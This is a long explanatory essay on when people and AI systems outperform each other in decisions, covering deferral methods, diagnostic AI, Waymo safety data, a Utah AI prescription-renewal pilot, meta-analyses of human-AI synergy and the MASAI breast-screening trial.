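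People have trouble telling new information from repetition. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a tumour, and a bright spot on the scan raises the odds to 4 to 1. The radiologist sees the spot and puts the chance at 80%. The AI also gives 80%. If the AI found independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the chance to 94%, but if it relied on the same spot, the chance is still 80%. Treating repeated evidence as new is called correlation neglect, and the radiologist can't tell from the AI's answer alone whether she is doing it.

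She may also not know how good the AI is at her kind of problem. A scientist can easily get a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but to find out how many predictions are right, someone has to run the experiments. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can still be sure of improving on her own estimates. They measure how strongly two quantities rise and fall together by their covariance. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the AI's errors and her own. In their basic model, where errors follow a bell curve, she can safely give the AI's prediction some weight only if

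γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her estimates that is due to error).

If a quarter of that variation is error, γ must be less than a quarter of δ. For an expert with only 5% error, γ must be less than a twentieth of δ, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes removes the guarantee. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or run in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough. This is a guarantee of augmentation, since Byun and Wilder compare the result with the person alone and not with the AI.

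Campagner and colleagues suggest that designers might require users to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that they think the case through. This takes time, but it creates the only record of H, the user's judgement without the AI. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether a radiologist reached the AI's answer herself or copied it.

### Rules for combining two answers

A hospital could combine the two answers by a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to the radiologist. For example, it could report a tumour only if both the radiologist and the AI see one. They disagree on 250 of the 1,000 cases, and the rule reports "no tumour" for all of these. If 200 of those 250 patients are healthy, the rule scores 900, counting the 700 cases that both get right. That is well above the AI's 850. At another hospital with the same totals, only 50 of the 250 might be healthy,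 and the rule would score 750, which is worse than either alone. The radiologist's accuracy is 80% and the AI's 85% at both hospitals, so you can't tell from these figures whether the rule will help. Even when it scores 900, the rule misses 50 tumours that one of the two had found.

Another option is to give the person and the AI each a weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a doctor and an algorithm that grade a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2, and the combined error for each type is a weighted average of the doctor's error and the algorithm's.

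| Doctor's error (types 1 and 2) | Algorithm's error (types 1 and 2) | Weight on the doctor (types 1 and 2) | Combined error, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, each side has the most influence where it is worse, and the result is worse than either alone. Giving each side the most influence where it is better helps, but not enough to beat the algorithm alone. The doctor and the algorithm achieve synergy only in the bottom row, where their strengths differ more sharply. A constant weight can't produce synergy, because it gives an average between 0.5 and 0.75. No other weighting can either if one side is at least as good as the other on every type of patient.

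These proofs assume that, for each type of patient, the error of the combined decision lies between the doctor's error and the algorithm's. This assumption can be too pessimistic for numerical grades. If the doctor gives a 4, the algorithm gives a 2 and the true grade is 3, the average of their grades is correct.

Under the same assumption, synergy can't make every group better off than with the doctor alone. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor for every group, and then the pair couldn't beat the algorithm. In the bottom row, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. If those patients mostly belong to one ethnic group, a hospital should hesitate to call this an improvement.

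Confidence looks like a better guide than a fixed weight for combining human and machine predictions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, combine the two with a statistical model that allows for the different ways people and machines express confidence. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that stated confidence can't guarantee success, even when it is *calibrated*. A radiologist is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the scans to which she gives an 80% chance of a tumour do show one.

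A sensible rule for combining two judgments, such as following the more confident side, can be less accurate than either side alone. For example, a radiologist gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of a tumour, and 80 of them have one. The AI gives 80 of these scans a 90% chance, and 72 have a tumour. It gives the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 have one. Both are calibrated. On those 20 scans, the radiologist is 80% sure of a tumour and the AI is only 60% sure that there is none, so the rule reports a tumour and is wrong 12 times. Over all 100 scans, the rule is right on 80, while the AI alone would be right on 84. If the two swap roles on another 100 scans, each alone is right on 164 of the 200, but the rule is right on only 160. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

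The radiologist's 80% is accurate for all her scans together but not for the ones on which the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues show that no fixed rule based on the two probabilities avoids this problem. Unless the rule essentially always follows the radiologist or essentially always follows the AI, it does worse on some set of cases than the less accurate of the two. Overall accuracies are cruder than these probabilities, so a rule based only on them can't reliably produce synergy either. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a rule may still work well in a particular hospital.

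There are ways around the theorem. A rule can safely follow a side that is completely certain and calibrated, so one side could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Someone who has seen the professor's plaster cast is in roughly this position, but being 95% sure isn't enough. Majority votes also work when errors are independent, but nobody can ensure that they are when a person and an AI study the same scan. The most practical remedy is to collect cases where the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth are known, and use them to learn when to believe each one.

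### Deferral

In *deferral*, the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which takes into account how well the person will do, whereas the obvious method uses only the AI's uncertainty. They imagine an AI that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should keep those cases despite its doubts. It should also pass cases it is fairly sure about to the doctor if the doctor is surer. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, the AI should pass along fewer of that group's cases.

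Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use it. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to pass on a case x when

the highest value of Pr(Y = y | x) ≤ Pr(M = Y | x),

where Y is the truth, y a possible answer and M the expert's answer. The left side is the AI's chance of being right if it gives its best answer, and the right side is the expert's chance. An AI with a 70% chance should defer to a doctor with an 80% chance but not to one with 60%.

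To learn this policy, the AI needs past cases with both the correct answer and the doctor's. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers, so the model divides 100% among "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer". On each training case, the error is −log of the share given to the correct answer. If the doctor was right, −log of the share given to "defer" is added. Training therefore raises the share for "defer" on the kinds of case that the doctor handles well. For example, if 70% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a tumour and the doctor is right on 80% of these scans, the average error is lowest when the shares are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8. That gives 39% for "tumour", 17% for "no tumour" and 44% for "defer", so the AI passes the scan to the doctor. If the doctor were right only 60% of the time, "tumour" would have the largest share and the AI would give that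 answer itself.

Developers could instead train the classifier first and add the rejector later, but then the classifier can't adapt to the doctor. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialize in the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. This classifier is worse by the usual measure, because it would fail on most cases alone, but it performs better in combination with the expert.

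Later research has made deferral more flexible. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts, who may be people or other AI models, and includes methods for adding deferral to an already trained model. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert also charges a fee, so the system consults a specialist only if the expected improvement justifies the fee.

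Deferral saves more work than asking a doctor to review every case, but it loses some of what she could contribute. She never sees the cases the AI keeps, and the rejector can use only the AI's information. If that information leaves out a rare but decisive fact about a patient, the rejector can't detect that the case should go to the doctor. The rejector also relies on records of doctors' past performance. If the hospital hires new doctors, or its current ones get worse at a task they now seldom practise, the rejector will keep assigning cases wrongly until somebody retrains it on new records.

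## The case for taking people out where AI is better

Deferring to a doctor is worthwhile only if she handles some cases better than the AI and somebody can tell which ones. Otherwise, sending her a case delays the patient's care and makes an error more likely. Paul Meehl was one of the first to argue for removing the expert on these grounds, long before machine learning. In 1957 he wrote that a clinician should very seldom trust her own judgment over the formula unless the exception is as clear as a broken leg.

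### Formulas against experts

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would break parole or which psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues did the same comparison across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which weakens the argument that meeting a person reveals important facts a formula would miss.

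A formula can even beat the expert it copies. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from a personality test, and built a formula to imitate each one. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they imitated, because they applied the clinician's rule every time. Suppose a doctor's rule is right for 80% of patients, but with one patient in ten she is tired or distracted and does the opposite. She is right for 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74%, of patients, while a formula that always applies her rule is right for 80%.

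These studies support taking people out of only part of the work. The formulas combined facts that somebody had already collected, so a person still had to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

### An AI that orders its own tests

AI can now gather more of the information about a patient itself. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in a study *Science* published on 22 October 2026, chooses what to ask and which tests to order, then names a disease. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

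*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and it counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means that any error would hardly change the patient's treatment. Doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

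The simulation leaves out parts of a doctor's job, such as dealing with patients who forget symptoms or lie about drinking. It also leaves out the physical examination, because the gatekeeper reports the findings in clinical language. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper, which has access to the diagnosis, makes up a plausible result. Every patient in the harder set also had a disease notable enough for a journal to publish the case. Most people who see a generalist do not, and a system tuned to find rare diseases could harm them with needless tests. The benchmark partly guards against this by adding up the cost of the tests, and a cheaper version of MAI-DxO still scored 81%. But nobody was treated, so the scores don't measure whether patients would get better.

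The doctors were also at a disadvantage, because a generalist would normally call a specialist for cases like these. Access to reference works alone raised their score by 14 points. In other comparisons, the AI had a smaller lead or mixed results. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model got emergency diagnoses right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes another study, which found that models are good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list to decide what to rule out first.

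All the reported MAI-DxO scores are for the AI alone or for doctors alone. Before removing the doctor, a hospital would want to know how well a doctor does when working with the AI. The scores do suggest that she would find it hard to improve on the AI's results. If her errors and the AI's were unrelated, then out of 100 hard cases only she would be right on about 6 and only the AI on about 53. Even if she corrected the AI on all 6, she would make the results worse by overturning more than about one in nine of those 53. The argument for removal is most persuasive here, because even a conscientious doctor who is good at spotting the AI's mistakes could do net harm. It applies to generalists on very hard cases. On the emergency cases, the same calculation gives 9 and 42, so she could wrongly overturn the AI more often before doing net harm.

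Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with it, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, the task will be triage in the emergency waiting room, or deciding who needs care first.

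### Driving without a driver

The evidence from driving is better in one respect, because the outcomes are real injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its own crash record with that of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

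Since Waymo did the analysis, the human benchmark needs a close look. The company took crashes that police had recorded in its cities and kept only those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most, because a taxi that spends its day in a busy centre faces more risk than the average car. Finally, it raised the benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought never to report. This last step favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters. The adjustment for districts is harder for an outsider to judge and may matter more, since the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage shrinks to 65%.

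The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study relies on Waymo for the mileage and includes only 64 driverless crashes, but two different methods gave almost the same result for injuries.

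Neither result covers the events that followed in November 2026. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

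Almost any human driver would understand a row of police cars blocking the road, even one who had never seen it before. A system can fail at this and still have an excellent average, because such situations are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose Waymo's cars met one every million miles and injured someone one time in five. Their injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.87 per million miles, still less than a quarter of the human rate. The freeway incidents are therefore a poor argument for putting drivers back on city streets, but they are a good reason not to assume that a record from one kind of road will hold on another. Because every Waymo car runs the same software, the cars are also more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes, and several of them drove into this closure.

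### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Regulators have begun to let AI make some medical decisions alone. Vara has permission to file reports on normal breast scans, and in a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions through a chatbot. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene.

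Supporters of letting AI renew prescriptions argue that waiting for a person to approve them delays treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle, who says that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. Pavelle has a product to sell, and a patient who runs out of refills does not always stop treatment. Still, requiring a human decision can leave someone without blood-pressure tablets while they wait for an appointment, and comparisons of diagnostic accuracy don't count that harm.

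Utah allows the chatbot to renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, from a list of about 190 common drugs with no injectables. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors must review the output for the first 250 patients and that the system can automatically pass cases to a doctor. In the second phase doctors check 10% of cases, and in the third a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its results show how the AI performs when a doctor reviews every renewal.

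Of every 1,000 requests in the first five months, the AI recommended renewing about 720. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65, and neither doctor would have approved about 22 of them on the information the AI had gathered. The AI did not recommend renewing the remaining 280 requests, and doctors thought it had been too cautious with 87 of them.

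These figures are encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise agreement, as it did from 91% to 97%, but could not lower it. Agreement between a doctor and an AI also doesn't show how the drug affected the patient.

Sampling in the later phases changes the reviewer's job from checking every renewal to looking for repeated mistakes. If doctors check one renewal in ten, they will see about 2 of the 22 doubtful ones. That may be enough to notice that the AI keeps mishandling a particular drug and to have it fixed, but the other 20 patients will already have received their tablets.

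Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news and in the spring called for its suspension, citing side effects and drug interactions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board. One open issue was whether the AI should have to check the patient's health record, which might list a drug the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of such access against what prescribers elsewhere in American healthcare usually know when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew without opening the record.

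### Where supporters would stop

Few people who make this case want to remove humans everywhere. They first ask for measurable outcomes. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so the IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer "on a limited scale" and said that the present data system could not monitor a large expansion. Outcomes are even harder to measure in hiring, because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Its software can therefore make the same mistake for years without the mistake showing up in its record.

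Conditions also have to stay roughly as they were when the system's performance was measured. A formula that predicts relapse in one hospital needs checking again in the next, and Waymo's trouble on freeways is another example. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that people don't always make the better decisions. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide on launching nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a person. Engineers can test an interceptor repeatedly, but there is no record of nuclear launches from which to estimate an error rate.

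Someone must also remain liable. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. When American regulators authorized it in 2018, its maker accepted responsibility for its errors and insured itself against them. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Perrone interviewed, does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards like those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence.

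### What accuracy leaves out

A critic can accept every number so far and still believe that respect for a person requires giving her a hearing from someone who can relent. How much this weakens the case for removal depends on the decision. A passenger is owed a safe arrival, and it would be strange to prefer a more dangerous driver because he was human. The objection is stronger for prescription renewals, and the pilot already partly meets it by sending requests the AI won't renew to a doctor. It is strongest for decisions such as parole or the refusal of a benefit, where the person has circumstances to explain and the outcome is hard to measure anyway.

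A patient who is refused a drug knows it and can complain, but a woman whose breast scan the software has wrongly filed as normal is told that nothing is wrong. She has no reason to ask for a hearing, so a right to one would not help her. She needs the most accurate reader available, and it would be hard to justify giving her a worse one out of respect.

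## Whether a person and an AI outperform the better of the two

The most accurate reader of a scan might be the AI, the radiologist or the two together, and a hospital can only find out by measuring all three on the same cases. Most experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't, without testing the AI alone. They can show whether the AI improves people's performance (augmentation), but not whether the pair outperforms the better of the two (synergy). Vaccaro and colleagues therefore collected experiments that measured all three.

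### What 106 experiments found

They searched three research databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments. Many of these tested several versions of the AI or used several measures of success, so the final analysis has 370 results.

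One experiment might measure accuracy and another the quality of a text. To compare such results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people average 70% alone and 75% with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is just under 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

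The table shows their main results. If the 95% interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when the person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
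| Synergy when the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy with a fixed division of labour | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people working with an AI would score about 6 points more than people alone, but about 2 points less than the better of the person and the AI working alone. On average, the AI helped people, but using only the better of the two would have produced better results.

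In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed list of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, and it is based on only 34 results. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, overstated the finding by saying that teams on many creative tasks were "often better than the best" of the two. There is even less evidence on dividing the work, because only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect synergy, and neither did the type of participant.

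The comparison is slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher in any one experiment by chance, and the team then has to beat that higher score. This bias is small when one partner is much better than the other, so it can't explain the large loss when the AI is better.

A more serious limit is that results differ widely between experiments. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in synergy, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments also took place mostly in laboratories, with AI that is now old. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, so other ways of combining people and AI were tested much less.

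### Fake reviews and birds

People working with an AI tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better alone, and to fall short of it when the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks. When people had to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

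Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The figures are consistent with this. Someone who adopted the AI's answer for a random 78% of the hotel reviews would also have averaged 69%. Choosing at random between the two answers could not produce the 90% average for birds, because that is higher than the score of either the people or the AI alone.

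The averages don't show how often people and the AI were wrong on the same items, but they do limit how well people could have settled their disagreements with the AI. If people kept every answer they shared with the AI, then among the items that only one of the two got right, the final answer was correct for somewhere between 57% and 78% of the hotel reviews and between 78% and 100% of the birds. So people did settle their disagreements with the AI better in the bird task.

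But this needn't be because they were better than the AI at identifying birds. A person can check the AI's answer against the bird's beak in the picture, whereas a fake review may contain nothing to check it against.

A simpler possible explanation for the general reversal is that people favour their own answers to the same degree whether they or the AI is more accurate. Suppose that, when only one of the two is right, people keep 90% of their own correct answers but adopt only 50% of the AI's. If, out of 100 cases, only the person is right on 25 and only the AI is right on 10, the final decision is right on 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 of those 35 cases, more than the person's 25. If those two numbers are swapped, the final decision is right on 9 + 12.5 = 21.5, fewer than the AI's 25.

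### Seven studies of doctors

We can only tell these explanations apart if we know what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues have this information for seven medical studies, in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their case counts, cover the cases in which either the doctor's first diagnosis or the AI's was right, but not both.

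| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors kept their own correct answer | Doctors adopted the AI's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
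| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Synergy appeared in only three studies, the ones in which doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI helped the doctors, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". In their view, a strong AI discourages doctors from stepping in, so nobody corrects its mistakes.

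Their own counts suggest that doctors in the four studies without synergy overrode the AI too often. These doctors gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times, but kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 1,339 times. A hospital that believed its doctors deferred too much might encourage them to challenge the AI more, and make its results worse.

The three endoscopy tasks in the middle of the table come from one study of 274 medical professionals, so they are a good test of Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people judge advice better when they are better at the task. The doctors adopted the AI's correct answers about a third of the time in all three tasks, and were a little worse at keeping their own correct answers for colitis. This doesn't fit the explanation, which predicts that they would use the AI best for colitis, where they were more accurate than it was. Colitis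 produced synergy because the doctors were already more accurate than the AI and mostly kept their own answers, as the simpler explanation predicts.

Five of the seven studies, including all three of these, used a simulated AI. Doctors adopted most of the AI's correct answers only in the two studies with a real AI, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. Two studies are too few to show that using a real AI was the reason, but they do show that doctors can take advice much better than they did in the other five.

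Making doctors commit to a diagnosis first, as Campagner and colleagues recommend, is not enough to produce synergy. All seven studies did this, and four found no synergy. Writing down an answer first may even make people more reluctant to change it.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. For a while, it therefore seemed possible that newer AI would close the gap.

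Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. As before, augmentation was positive (0.53, close to the earlier figure) and synergy was negative (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, synergy was −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

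AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30, which is a small sample for an analysis of this size. The synergy figure also depends on a minority of the experiments, because only 54 of the 451 tested the AI alone. The researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

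Teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports a tentative finding from three experiments in the 2024 analysis. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as something to investigate further, because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

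In medicine, doctors using an AI have scored lower than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. They scored 74% with their usual resources and 76% with access to GPT-4, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez found no other randomized trial of this kind of open-ended diagnosis. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled a wider range of studies and concluded more cautiously that, in studies testing clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

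Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report an exception. They analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved with a model that scored only 39% alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, which they can't have done by copying its answers.

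Riedl and Weidmann think the conversation made the difference. They applied the same method to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply to it. In those experiments, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. In a conversation, someone who doubts an answer can ask the AI for its steps and find the one that is wrong.

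The doctors in the GPT-4 trial could also question the model, so conversation is not enough on its own. Part of the gain might also come from asking the AI a second time, and a fairer comparison would let the AI answer twice on its own. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models answer many more such questions correctly, which leaves a person less to add.

The people who did best alone did not always do best with the AI. People benefited more from the AI if they were good at inferring what information it had, though they were no better at solving problems alone. A hospital that picks its most accurate radiologists to work with an AI may therefore pass over others who would do better with it.

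### Changing who reads the scan

In nearly all these experiments, the AI advised and a person decided. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, changed how the work was organized.

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a procedure in which an AI first rated the risk of cancer in each exam. One radiologist then read the exams with a low or intermediate rating, and two read those with a high rating, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the researchers measured a 44.2% reduction in readings compared with double reading.

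The radiologists found more cancers with less work. Sánchez reports 6.4 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (interval 9% to 51%). This does not yet prove a benefit, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The number of *interval cancers* is a better sign. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

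*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new procedure might have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The study met its goal of showing that the new procedure was at most 20% worse, but it did not show that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that the AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

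Other results favour the AI more clearly. Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without the AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI differs in three ways from experiments that give a radiologist advice. First, the benefit in an advice experiment depends on the person knowing when to believe the AI. In MASAI, the AI's rating also determined which exams got a second reader, so it could improve the results even if radiologists weighed advice as poorly as the doctors in the knee study. Second, equal accuracy can count as a success, because a screening programme saves a great deal of scarce labour if one radiologist with an AI matches two radiologists. An advice experiment that found equal accuracy would record no gain. Third,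 the trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk ratings and how much from the highlighted areas.

MASAI also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it demonstrates something like augmentation for a screening programme but doesn't test for synergy. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing it. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, report that one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist and the AI together therefore found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone. This comparison leaves out false alarms, and radiologists met to discuss even the exams that only the AI had flagged, so people still helped decide whom to recall. Ciurescu and colleagues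 conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader or a sorting tool, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

Nobody can measure synergy for some redesigned work. During a colonoscopy, software can watch the video and mark possible growths while the doctor steers the instrument and decides what to remove. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The 2024 analysis would have excluded this trial because the software can't perform the procedure alone, so its average omits some of the work in which people and AI depend on each other most.

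### What each side can claim

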